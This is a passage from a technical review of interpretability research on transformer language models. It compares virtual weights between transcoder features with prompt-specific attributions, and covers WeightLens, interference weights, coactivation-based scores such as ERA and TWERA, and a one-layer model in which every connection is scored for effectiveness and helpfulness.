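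WeightLens has two steps meant to remove such connections. The first assumes that a weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. For each earlier layer, WeightLens computes the virtual weight from every source into the target and converts each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean. It keeps sources with a z-score above 3. For token embeddings, the threshold is 4 in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

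A threshold of 3 is fairly lenient for dictionaries of this size. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each layer would pass by chance. A target in layer 20, with 20 layers before it, would have more than 400 such sources. The embedding threshold of 4.5 is far stricter, and only about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would pass it by chance.

The second step is a single-token check. WeightLens works through the model from the first layer to the last, and each target takes its candidate tokens from the sources that passed the threshold. If a source responds to "plots", for example, "plots" becomes a candidate for the target. WeightLens then runs the model on each candidate by itself and discards those that do not activate the target. For L21F199, this helped separate the insect words from the rest.

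This check tests whether all the target's inputs and its bias are together enough to activate it in a text with no context. It does not measure attribution, because a source can make a large positive contribution and still fail the check if the target also requires input from the surrounding words.

L3F9607 shows how this can happen. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes it as active on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It has a strong and sensible-looking connection from L2F13784, which is active on "plots" and "plotted". But neither word activates L3F9607 by itself. The token "receptor" does, and it also appears often in the texts on which the feature is most active. WeightLens therefore keeps "receptor" and drops "plots" and "plotted", even though they fit Neuronpedia's description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat this as a probable false negative,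 and say that the weights alone cannot settle whether the connection matters. An attribution graph for a few lines of plotting code could settle that question.

The middle layers of Gemma-2-2B are the most difficult. Many of their features are active only in particular contexts, and their weights are especially noisy. For L12F3146, a feature for words that describe a process or method, some connections look meaningful, but nothing in the weights distinguishes them from the others. Few layer 12 features pass the check, even though only about 6 of the layer's features are active on an average token. Mistakes here would also spread to later features, which inherit their candidate tokens from earlier ones.

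WeightLens found at least one confirmed token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures don't measure how many features have weights that predict their attributions. A feature can pass because of a token embedding, without any connection from another feature. For example, L3F9607 passes because of the token "receptor", although the check rejected its most plausible feature connection. Even a feature whose weights rank its inputs perfectly can fail if no single token is enough to activate it.

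The share falls in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama but not in those of GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that the cause may be rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that the two newer models use and GPT-2 lacks.

They do test how well the confirmed tokens describe a feature's behaviour on text. One score, clarity, is high if new text written to fit the description activates the feature much more than ordinary text does. Another, purity, is high if the feature is active only on text that fits the description. They compare these descriptions with ones that a language model wrote after seeing the texts on which each feature was most active. In layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, the weight-based descriptions scored higher for clarity (0.71 against 0.53) but lower for purity (0.65 against 0.74). The same pattern held in all ten layers tested.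 Tokens found through the weights tend to activate the feature, but the feature is also active on text that those tokens don't describe.

### Earlier case studies in GPT-2 small

The two 2024 papers that introduced transcoders for circuit analysis each included case studies in GPT-2 small and combined fixed weights with information from particular prompts.

In a blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues picked transcoder features at random and tried to work out what each one responded to without reading the texts that activated it. They could still use the attributions on those texts. In one case, they traced a feature's input back to early features and used de-embeddings to find which tokens those early features responded to. They concluded that the original feature was active on semicolons that separate works in parenthetical citations. When they looked at the texts, they found such citations.

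The blind test took the meaning of the early features from the fixed weights and everything else from the prompts, including which early features were active and which attention heads carried their contributions. It is therefore good evidence that the two sources are enough together, but it does not show what the weights could have revealed alone. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe the case studies as mainly manual analysis and credit them with showing that tokens found through the weights can match those found through activations.

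The second subject was the greater-than circuit, which lets GPT-2 small complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Dunefsky and colleagues took the three features in the layer-10 transcoder whose activations varied most with the starting year. For every two-digit number, they calculated how strongly it would activate each feature as the starting year and how much the feature would promote it as the final year. A feature that responds to early years and promotes later ones helps the model give a sensible answer.

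Both calculations used fixed weights, but activations on prompts determined which features to examine. The starting year comes at an earlier token than the prediction, so its influence must pass through attention. The match between weights and behaviour therefore concerns attention-direct paths, whose fixed part differs from the virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues also set all but the most important features of the layer to zero and measured how much of the preference for later years survived. A small number of features preserved more of it than the same number of neurons. This confirms that the features affect the output, but it doesn't test whether their weights rank their inputs correctly.

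The other paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* by Ge and colleagues, calls the hope behind fixed weights "edge invariance". They argue that if a target's main source is active again on another input, the target can largely be expected to activate again too, unless sources with negative connections have also become active. They infer this from the algebra and do not measure how often it holds. The argument also assumes that the source is active enough the second time.

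Ge and colleagues used transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the token embeddings and the attention outputs, most of them with 24,576 features before pruning. Their title uses "local" for circuits that explain an intermediate feature and "global" for circuits that run all the way to the model's output, but both kinds are specific to particular inputs.

One local circuit explains a target feature in layer 1 that is active inside square brackets. On texts such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the target's main source is an opening-bracket feature in layer 0, which contributes 104.1% of the target's activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". A share can exceed 100% because other inputs are negative. At "3", one bracket has already closed and a closing-bracket feature lowers the target's activation, so the remaining inputs must together subtract more than twice the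 final activation.

On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passes through a single attention head. The weights through this head are the same at every token, but its attention to the bracket starts strong and weakens as the sentence goes on, so nearer brackets activate the target feature more. The weights correctly show which tokens raise and lower the feature, but they do not determine by how much.

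Another circuit involves a feature that helps the model repeat a capital letter. In a sentence containing "WebM" twice, this target feature is active at the second "Web" and promotes "M". A layer-0 feature for the first "M" supplies 35.0% of the target feature's activation, and seven other features supply another 33.0%. Most of this arrives through one head in layer 5. The attributions into the target hold the attention pattern fixed, so Ge and colleagues needed a separate calculation to explain why that head attends to the first "M". They found that a feature for "Web" at the current token matches a feature at the first "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web".

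To check their circuits, Ge and colleagues added up the attributions from the nodes where each graph begins. In a linear graph, this total equals the activation that the circuit accounts for, so they could calculate it without changing the model. This avoids a known problem with removing components, which is that other parts of a model sometimes compensate. But it checks the accounting for only one input, so it can't show whether the same connections would matter on another. Ge and colleagues also warn that their analysis may not generalise.

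### Different prompts, different sources

The last example from Ge and colleagues is a pair of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary" in either order. They found that the model used the same attention heads for both prompts but different features.

The main route uses a feature for an item that follows "and" when "Mary" comes second, but a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic of the text when "Mary" comes first. The paper calls the features in the two circuits completely different, which slightly overstates the difference, since its appendix lists several that play the same part in both, such as those for "John" and "and". Still, a graph for one version would have been a poor guide to the other, even though the weights were the same.

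Golimblevskaia and colleagues looked for this kind of variation more systematically. For each target feature, they sampled 100 texts that covered its full range of activation and recorded which features and attention heads contributed significantly on each text. They then grouped texts with similar sets of contributors. In Gemma-2-2B, targets averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

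The groups can be very different. For L21F612, one group of texts concerned parts of the body, and its sources included features for anatomy, joints and bone disease. Another group's sources included features for dashes and for expressions containing dashes, such as "by-the-book". A single list of the largest weights into L21F612 would mix these sources and could not show which ones occur on the same texts.

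Even when a feature's texts fall into several groups, the weights could rank the active sources correctly in each group. This could be the case if the anatomy features are inactive on the texts with dashes. The number of groups also depends on the settings. With one setting, a feature for colours had separate groups for white clothing and for green or black containers, while a looser setting put all its texts in one group. A few sources contributed on most texts for both the colour feature and L21F612. These sources were active very often, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues could not interpret them.

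### The choice of examples

The feature for "all" is an easy test for fixed weights. It responds to one word in its various forms, and the prompt ends with that word. L18F8684, a strong source in both graphs, responds to the same word, so it is almost certain to be active on this prompt. Inactive sources are one of the main reasons weights and attributions differ, and this prompt largely avoids that problem. A feature that depends on the topic of a paragraph would be a harder test.

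Golimblevskaia and colleagues write that many strong weights match the connections in attribution graphs, but they don't report how many features they compared or how many matched. They chose their failure cases to illustrate particular problems, so we can't estimate a rate from those cases either. Ge and colleagues wrote or selected their inputs to bring out the behaviour they were studying. Dunefsky and colleagues chose features at random for their blind test, but they tested whether a person could work out a feature's meaning, not whether two rankings agreed.

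Hand-picked cases can still settle some questions. The "all" feature shows that strong weights can identify large contributors in a model with billions of parameters. A token with a top embedding score may still fail to activate the feature, as "Penh" shows. Estimating how often weights and attributions agree requires many randomly chosen features. If they agreed for one random feature, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. If they agreed for ten out of ten, it could still be as low as 74%. Ameisen and colleagues' feature for saying the name of a game and the individual features in Turner and colleagues' tiny model are also single examples, but both have scores calculated over many texts.

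## Comparisons over large text samples

No published study appears to report a rank correlation or a top-*k* overlap between virtual weights and attributions for many randomly chosen targets over many texts.

Comparing virtual weights with attributions over a large text sample is computationally feasible. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma-2-2B's transcoder features on 24 million tokens in about five hours on one A100 GPU. Computing the contributions to 1,000 features, on 100 texts each, took about eight more hours. The virtual weights need only a matrix multiplication, so testing how well they predicted those contributions would have added little computing time.

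The closest published correlations compare one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and do not involve the fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.69 for features in the part of the model that handles the image and 0.56 in the part that handles the text. The Pearson correlations, which depend on the values and not only on their order, were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.76. The two measures agreed well for the strongest pairs of text features, but the order among the weaker pairs was largely noise. A rank correlation over virtual weights could have the same problem, because most of the weights are small.

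Researchers have instead compared the weights with simpler statistics, such as whether two features are ever active together and how much one contributes to the other on average. They did this mainly to deal with interference.

### Why a large weight can mean nothing

A model with more features than dimensions cannot place every feature at right angles to all the others, so a feature's decoder vector overlaps, usually only slightly, with the encoder vectors of many unrelated features. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Among 10 million unrelated sources, about three would have a weight above 0.16 by chance, and they would appear near the top of a list sorted by weight. This estimate is rough because trained features do not point in random directions.

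Olah and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to recover each one. The task needs only 100 connections, one from each feature to its own copy, but the compression creates weights between all 10,000 pairs. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the 100 useful weights were clearly positive again, while the others took values unrelated to those in the first model.

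In real models, useful weights and interference weights often overlap in size, so a simple threshold cannot separate them. To imitate this, Olah and colleagues built a harder toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a sparse, random set of connections to learn.

They also give two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between the weight a model has and the weight it would have with enough room for every feature. A weight of 0.5 that would ideally be 0.3 contains 0.2 of interference. Under the second, a whole weight counts as interference if it does not lower the model's loss, which measures its prediction error. Turner and colleagues adopt the second definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

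Testing how every weight affects the loss takes far too much compute in a large model, so Olah and colleagues used their toy model to try four scores that need less: the size of the raw weight, its average attribution, an average that counts strongly active targets more, and how often the weight has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many real weights they found.

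### Averaging attributions over a dataset

Ameisen and colleagues use two of these scores on real models. The simpler one is expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big].$$

ERA is the source feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight, averaged over all tokens, with tokens where the target feature is inactive counted as zero. It omits the normalisation factor and contributions that pass through attention heads.

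In a ranking of one target's sources, the data affect the order only through each source's mean activation on the tokens where the target is active. The target's frequency multiplies every source's score equally, so it doesn't change the order.

Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the second score gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

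$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

Suppose a target is active on ten of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 10 on two of them and 1 on the other eight. Two sources each have a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 5 on two of the ten tokens. Both have an ERA of 0.002, but if the first source is active on the two tokens where the target's activation is 10 and the second on two where it is 1, their TWERA values are 0.71 and 0.07 respectively.

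Both scores multiply the weight by a nonnegative number, so any nonzero score has the same sign as the weight. This guarantees some agreement, so even a clearly positive correlation between the weights and either score would be weak evidence that the weights predict attributions on individual prompts.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) uses a similar product for sparse autoencoders. It multiplies the overlap between two features' decoder vectors by the average product of their activations, and calls the result interference. Two features that never activate together therefore have no interference, however much their decoder vectors overlap. By contrast, Olah, Turner and their colleagues treat a large weight between two such features as a typical interference weight.

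### A feature for naming games

Ameisen and colleagues compared raw virtual weights with TWERA for a feature that promotes the name of a game as the next word in their 18-layer model. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear link to games. When they sorted the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense. The most interpretable connections from the ranking by virtual weight remained, including those to another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, while many unrelated ones dropped out.

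TWERA removes interference and also changes the raw-weight ranking of the remaining connections. Many extremely small virtual weights have strong TWERA values, and Ameisen and colleagues conclude that coactivation strongly changes which connections look important, beyond filtering out the large irrelevant ones. Since TWERA is the raw weight times an average activation, a tiny weight can rank highly only if its source is very active when the target is.

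Some of these sources may be active almost everywhere. Differences in feature scale could also contribute to the disagreement, because rescaling a source changes its raw weights but not its TWERA values. Putting the raw weights on a common scale could therefore remove some of the disagreement.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticise TWERA for often diverging from the raw weights, which they say makes it sensitive to the choice of dataset. But TWERA would diverge from the raw weights even if every dataset gave the same coactivation statistics. Its sensitivity to the dataset depends on how much those statistics change between datasets, and neither paper reports TWERA values for the same features on two datasets.

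The game feature is also a single example, and Ameisen and colleagues judged the two lists by how sensible they looked. How sensible a connection looks may not match how much it contributes.

### Weights between features that never meet

Ameisen and colleagues then checked whether large weights between unrelated features were common. They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally over the layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in the pruned attribution graphs. They computed the virtual weight of every connection into or out of these features, and called a weight "unused" if its two features never coactivated in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data.

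Most of the weights are small, and most of the small ones are unused. When the weights were grouped by size, many groups of small weights had fewer than 10% in use. A significant proportion of the largest positive weights were unused too, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, which only one weight in a million exceeds. This is more surprising, because someone looking for the model's most important connections would start with these weights. The CLTs for this model had between 300,000 and 10 million features, so 1,000 features would have between a few hundred and about 9,000 weights in that range.

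Turner and colleagues later say the observation was made in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, but the original appendix refers to the 18-layer model.

The result for small weights is roughly what chance would produce. In the largest CLT, 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token, so an average feature would be active about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. Two unrelated features of that frequency would have about a 1% chance of ever coactivating. Real features vary greatly in frequency, but most pairs should still be unused, whatever their weights. The large positive weights are more informative, because if they all represented connections that the model relies on, the features they connect should often be active together.

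An unused weight could still matter on text outside the sample, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. The risk depends on how often the source is active. If the source was active 1,300 times and the target was never active with it, the true coactivation rate is probably below 0.23% of the source's activations, at 95% confidence. If the source was active only 20 times, the rate could be as high as 14%. These limits assume independent tokens, but neighbouring tokens in a document are usually related, so the real limits are looser.

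Coactivation also does not prove that a weight is useful. Two features could often be active together while their weight pushes the target in a harmful direction, or while other inputs outweigh it. Turner and colleagues treat ERA and TWERA as approximations to what they call effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's output. They measure separately whether the change helps.

A map of a model drawn from weights alone can't account for how often features activate together. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts sparse-autoencoder features into groups and connects the groups in what it calls a structural connectome. The strength of a connection is the average cosine between the decoder vectors in one group and the encoder vectors of later features in the other. Using cosines removes the effect of vector length, and averaging many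 pairs should cancel some random interference. However, the average weights all pairs equally, regardless of how often they coactivate.

### Negative weights

Coactivation is an even less reliable guide to negative weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that large negative weights were notably rarer among pairs that coactivate than among all pairs. They were not surprised, because an active source with a strong negative weight can keep its target inactive.

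Suppose a target is active whenever its total input is above zero. It receives input from a source with an activation of 3, and its other inputs add up to 2. If the source's weight is −0.5, it contributes −1.5 and lowers the total to 0.5. The target stays active, so the −1.5 counts towards ERA. If the weight is −1, the total falls to −1 and the target becomes inactive, so the source adds nothing to ERA despite its stronger effect.

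Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit of this kind, in which features for well-known people and things suppress features that represent being unable to answer a question. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They warn that filtering weights by coactivation would miss important connections like these.

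Some large negative weights between features that never coactivate have no purpose. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Such weights can be harmless because ReLU turns any negative total into zero.

The coactivation count therefore cannot be used to tell a strong inhibitor from a harmless leftover. A better test would be to remove the source on texts where it is active and check whether the target becomes active. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggest looking in prompt graphs for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

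### Ten thousand addition problems

The other way to reduce interference is to study only the features that are active on one kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b between 0 and 99. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept the features active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between those features. For the 18-layer model, they also published the weights connecting 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition.

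Addition makes it possible to check what each feature does. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a 100 by 100 grid, with one square for each pair of numbers. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature that responds to final digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. For these prompts, the grid completely describes the feature.

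With the features restricted in this way, most of the connections made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers being added feed "lookup table" features, which detect combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These feed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. The attribution graph for 36+59 shows the same structure, so the weights capture a more general version of what the model did on that prompt.

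Narrowing the domain should improve predictions, partly because it removes sources that are never active on addition prompts and so always have zero attribution there. It also leaves far fewer unrelated sources that could have a large weight by chance. The 2,931 features form at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with tens of trillions in the largest CLT. If unrelated weights behaved like dot products of random vectors, a target with 10 million candidate sources would have about three weights above five standard deviations. With 2,931 candidates, the chance of finding one would be less than 1 in 1,000. Activations may also vary less among prompts with the same format, though Ameisen and colleagues do not report this.

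The coactivation study supports the idea that the choice of candidates matters. It also took its 1,000 features from those active on addition prompts. Many of their largest weights were unused when the candidates included the whole dictionary, but the weights were mostly interpretable when the candidates were limited to other addition features.

The researchers used activations to choose the features, so this does not test the weights alone. They also judged whether the connections made sense, rather than comparing them with attributions prompt by prompt. Almost any connection between two number features could seem reasonable. The grids reduce this risk, since a strong positive weight from "6 and 9" to "sum ends in 4" would be visibly wrong. Still, a comparison with randomly shuffled connections would have shown how many look sensible by chance.

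Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar match in their greater-than study of GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts that covered every two-digit ending of the starting year. For the layer-10 features they examined, both the layer-0 features with the strongest connections on the prompts and those with the strongest fixed connections responded to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test was also harder than the addition study in one respect, because the fixed ranking covered layer-0 features in general, not just those active on the task. But these connections pass through an attention head, so the match does not involve virtual weights.

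Ameisen and colleagues report some successes outside narrow domains. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found the connections between features across all text difficult to understand.

Even in addition, weights that match the dataset average perfectly can be wrong about every individual prompt. Consider an idealised feature for sums ending in 5, which is active on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts. Five lookup features feed it, one for each possible pair of final digits (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8), and each is active on 200 prompts. If all five have a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4, their ERA values are equal, as are their weights. But on each prompt where the sum ends in 5, one lookup feature contributes 2 and the other four contribute nothing. Each lookup feature's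 average contribution over those 1,000 prompts is 0.4, which doesn't match its contribution on any of them.

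## Every connection scored in a one-layer transformer

A coactivation count can show that a weight is in use, but not whether it changes the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues measured this effect in a language model small enough for them to score every connection. They estimated how much each of its roughly 331 million virtual weights changes the model's output. For several samples of weights, they also measured whether the change improves or worsens the predictions.

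### Six families of weights

The transformer has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The layer consists of four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. The residual stream has 256 dimensions and the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained the model on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. Its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats per token, while guessing evenly among all the tokens would give 8.32. (The nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats raises the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average.)

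A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP. Its error stays separate, as in an attribution graph, and feeds directly into the logits, the values that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities. With the error included, the expanded model reproduces the original exactly, but none of the connection scores below cover the error.

The model has no normalisation, so each path between its non-linear steps is a fixed product of matrices. The model has 5,120 possible inputs, one for each token and one for each of the 1,024 positions in a text. The sizes of the matrices determine the number of weights in each family.

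| Source | Target | Route | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logit | Residual stream | 21.0 |
| Current token or position | Feature | Residual stream | 21.0 |
| Feature | Logit | Residual stream | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position | Logit | One attention head | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position | Feature | One attention head | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | One attention head | 104.9 |

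The weights in the first three rows are dot products of the same form as a virtual weight between two features. But no family connects one feature to another, because all the features are in the same layer. The study's results therefore apply to virtual weights between features only by analogy.

The weights in the last row have no counterpart in an attribution graph, because they help determine where the heads attend, and a graph holds attention fixed. They make up almost a third of the total.

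### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight an effectiveness, which estimates how far the model's output distribution would move if the weight were absent. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, and they approximate it to second order. For a weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$, the formula is

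$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the activation of the source. If the source is a feature, $s$ is the feature's activation. If the source is the current token, $s$ is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. For a token that reaches the logit through a head, $s$ is the head's total attention to that token. The product $sw$ is the weight's attribution to the logit, so the formula squares the attribution, which discards its sign.

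The model gives token $j$ probability $p_j$. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is largest when $p_j$ is one half and almost zero when the token is nearly certain or nearly impossible, because changing the logit then barely changes the distribution. The expectation averages over about 537 million tokens of training text, including all those where the source is inactive.

Suppose a token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text. It has a weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of 0.00001 and a weight of 1 to a continuation with a probability of 0.1. The larger weight has an effectiveness of 0.00000002 nats, while the smaller weight has an effectiveness of 0.000045 nats, more than 2,000 times as much.

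Weights into features need an extra step, because a feature may be inactive. The transcoder's features use JumpReLU, which passes on the input $h$ if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. Turner and colleagues calculate how much the feature's activation $f$ would change without the weight:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(h - sw).$$

They then multiply $\Delta f$ by the feature's weights to all the logits and use the result to estimate the effect on the output. This method counts a source that keeps its target inactive, which ERA scores as zero. Negative weights account for about 31% of the total effectiveness across the model, so a score that excludes inhibition could miss a substantial part of it.

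Effectiveness has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a good influence from a bad one. Helpfulness does. It is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, and a negative value means that the model predicts better without the weight. For a weight into a logit, Turner and colleagues derive an exact formula, in which $t$ is the token that actually comes next:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big].$$

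If the weight is positive, the logarithm is negative. Removing the weight moves probability from token $j$ to the other tokens, which lowers the loss whenever one of them comes next. The second term adds to the loss when $j$ comes next. With an attribution of 2 and a probability of 0.01, removal lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats each time another token follows and raises it by about 1.99 nats when $j$ follows. The weight therefore helps if $j$ follows on more than about 0.43% of these occasions.

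When the attribution is small, expanding the logarithm shows how the two scores are related:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[sw\,(\mathbf{1}_{j=t}-p_j)\big] + \text{effectiveness}(w).$$

The first term compares how often $j$ comes next with the probability the model assigns to it, on text where the source is active. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately, it would bring this term to zero, and every weight with an effect would be at least slightly helpful. But the 331 million weights all come from 2.9 million parameters and the transcoder, so improving one weight changes many others. Training can therefore end with some harmful weights, for which the first term is negative and larger in magnitude than the effectiveness.

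There is no such shortcut for weights into features or attention scores. Turner and colleagues had to remove each weight and run the model on a lot of text, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They used the whole training set for the weights in their case studies and a billion tokens for their random samples.

### The largest weight from "IN"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which occurs in the capitalised titles of academic papers in its training text. After "IN", it has to predict "E". Turner and colleagues split the prediction into contributions from the current token and its position, from attention, and from the MLP. The highest-scoring continuations were " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively. "E" did not rank first in any of them, but it scored fairly high in all three.

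The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero and the first is always negative, so the weight makes the prediction worse every time "IN" appears. The effect is slight because the other contributions keep the probability of "utions" very low. The weight's effectiveness is about three orders of magnitude below that of the most effective weights from "IN".

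When the weights from "IN" are sorted by effectiveness, "T" ranks first and "E" second. The rest of the top few are also capitalised continuations that could plausibly follow "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gives much the same order for these top weights. Across all 4,096 weights from "IN", however, a weight's size is only weakly related to how helpful it is.

The two scores also have very different spreads. The weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, with a median about a third of the maximum. Effectiveness is closer to lognormal and varies by ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Its distribution has no gap separating effective weights from ineffective ones.

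The virtual weights from "IN" exactly predict its direct attributions to the logits. The source activation is 1 whenever "IN" is the current token, and there is no normalisation, so the direct attribution to each logit equals the virtual weight on every such prompt. "utions" therefore always receives the largest direct attribution from "IN", even though that attribution has almost no effect on the output.

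### Features with useful and misleading weights

Large weights are sometimes the important ones. One transcoder feature is active on Chinese text, and its largest weights are to the Chinese full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. (Most of these characters take three bytes to encode, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens is too small to include them all, so the model often has to predict a character in pieces.) The feature's strongest negative weights are to tokens such as " European" and " fran". Turner and colleagues found these large weights quite helpful, and sorting or filtering by effectiveness barely changed the list.

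Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are both ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights are also highly effective, so they remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mainly in the repeated declarations of Java, TypeScript and C# programs. Its direct weights give a misleading picture of its inputs. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, as if the feature responded to how far into the text a token was. The weight from the newline token is positive but weak, and many others are larger. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, even though the feature is sometimes weakly active on them.

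Position also affects the feature through the attention heads, and this input almost cancels the direct one. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts, 151 of which they chose because the feature was active in them. In a linear fit, the attention input fell by 0.993 for each increase of 1 in the direct input, and the fit explained 91.2% of the variation. Even at its largest, the sum of the two inputs was about 30% of what the feature needs to become active, so together they act as a small and nearly constant bias.

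Attention to earlier tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");", activates the feature. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights to the feature, so it needs more input to activate on them. The same input is therefore usually enough on a newline and too little on other whitespace. The direct weights mostly keep the feature inactive on the wrong tokens. Turner and colleagues worked out this mechanism by sorting the weights by effectiveness, which places the newline and whitespace weights near the top.

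An attribution graph could lead to the same mistake. On a given token, the direct attribution from its position equals the virtual weight, as it does for "IN". A list of attributions that separated the direct and attention routes would also show a large input from position, and the negative input that roughly cancels it would appear elsewhere in the list.

This kind of cancellation also occurs in transformers with more layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes measurements in a four-layer transformer, where later parts of the model removed about 90% of one attention head's output. The correlation between components that wrote information and components that erased it was −0.70. The researchers who took the measurements recommended checking direct attributions by intervening on the model.

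### Removing weights from the whole model

To see how the scores relate, Turner and colleagues took 1,111 weights from the six families and measured how helpful each was. They oversampled very effective weights, which are rare. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss, those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. When they ranked the same weights by raw size, only some families showed a similar gap.

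They then removed weights from the model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.0702 |

Removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of the unpruned model's 4.94-nat improvement in loss over uniform guessing. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the weights left, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

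Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning than removing the connections with the lowest effectiveness first. This could be partly because weights in different families are on different scales, since a weight of 1 to a logit has quite different consequences from a weight of 1 to an attention score. But pruning by effectiveness also did better within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

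Even so, the pruned model is too large for anyone to read. A random sample of 7,765 weights suggests that much of this size is unavoidable with these features. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of the sampled weights, negative for nearly 40%, and zero for the rest. Many of the positive values were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the weights were clearly helpful. The model has 331 million weights, so that leaves tens of millions to interpret.

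Fewer weights are needed if small losses are acceptable. In the sample, the combined helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. Keeping the best 2.43% of weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. In the whole model, 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. These estimates assume that the effects of separate weights add up, which is unlikely to be quite true when millions are removed at once.

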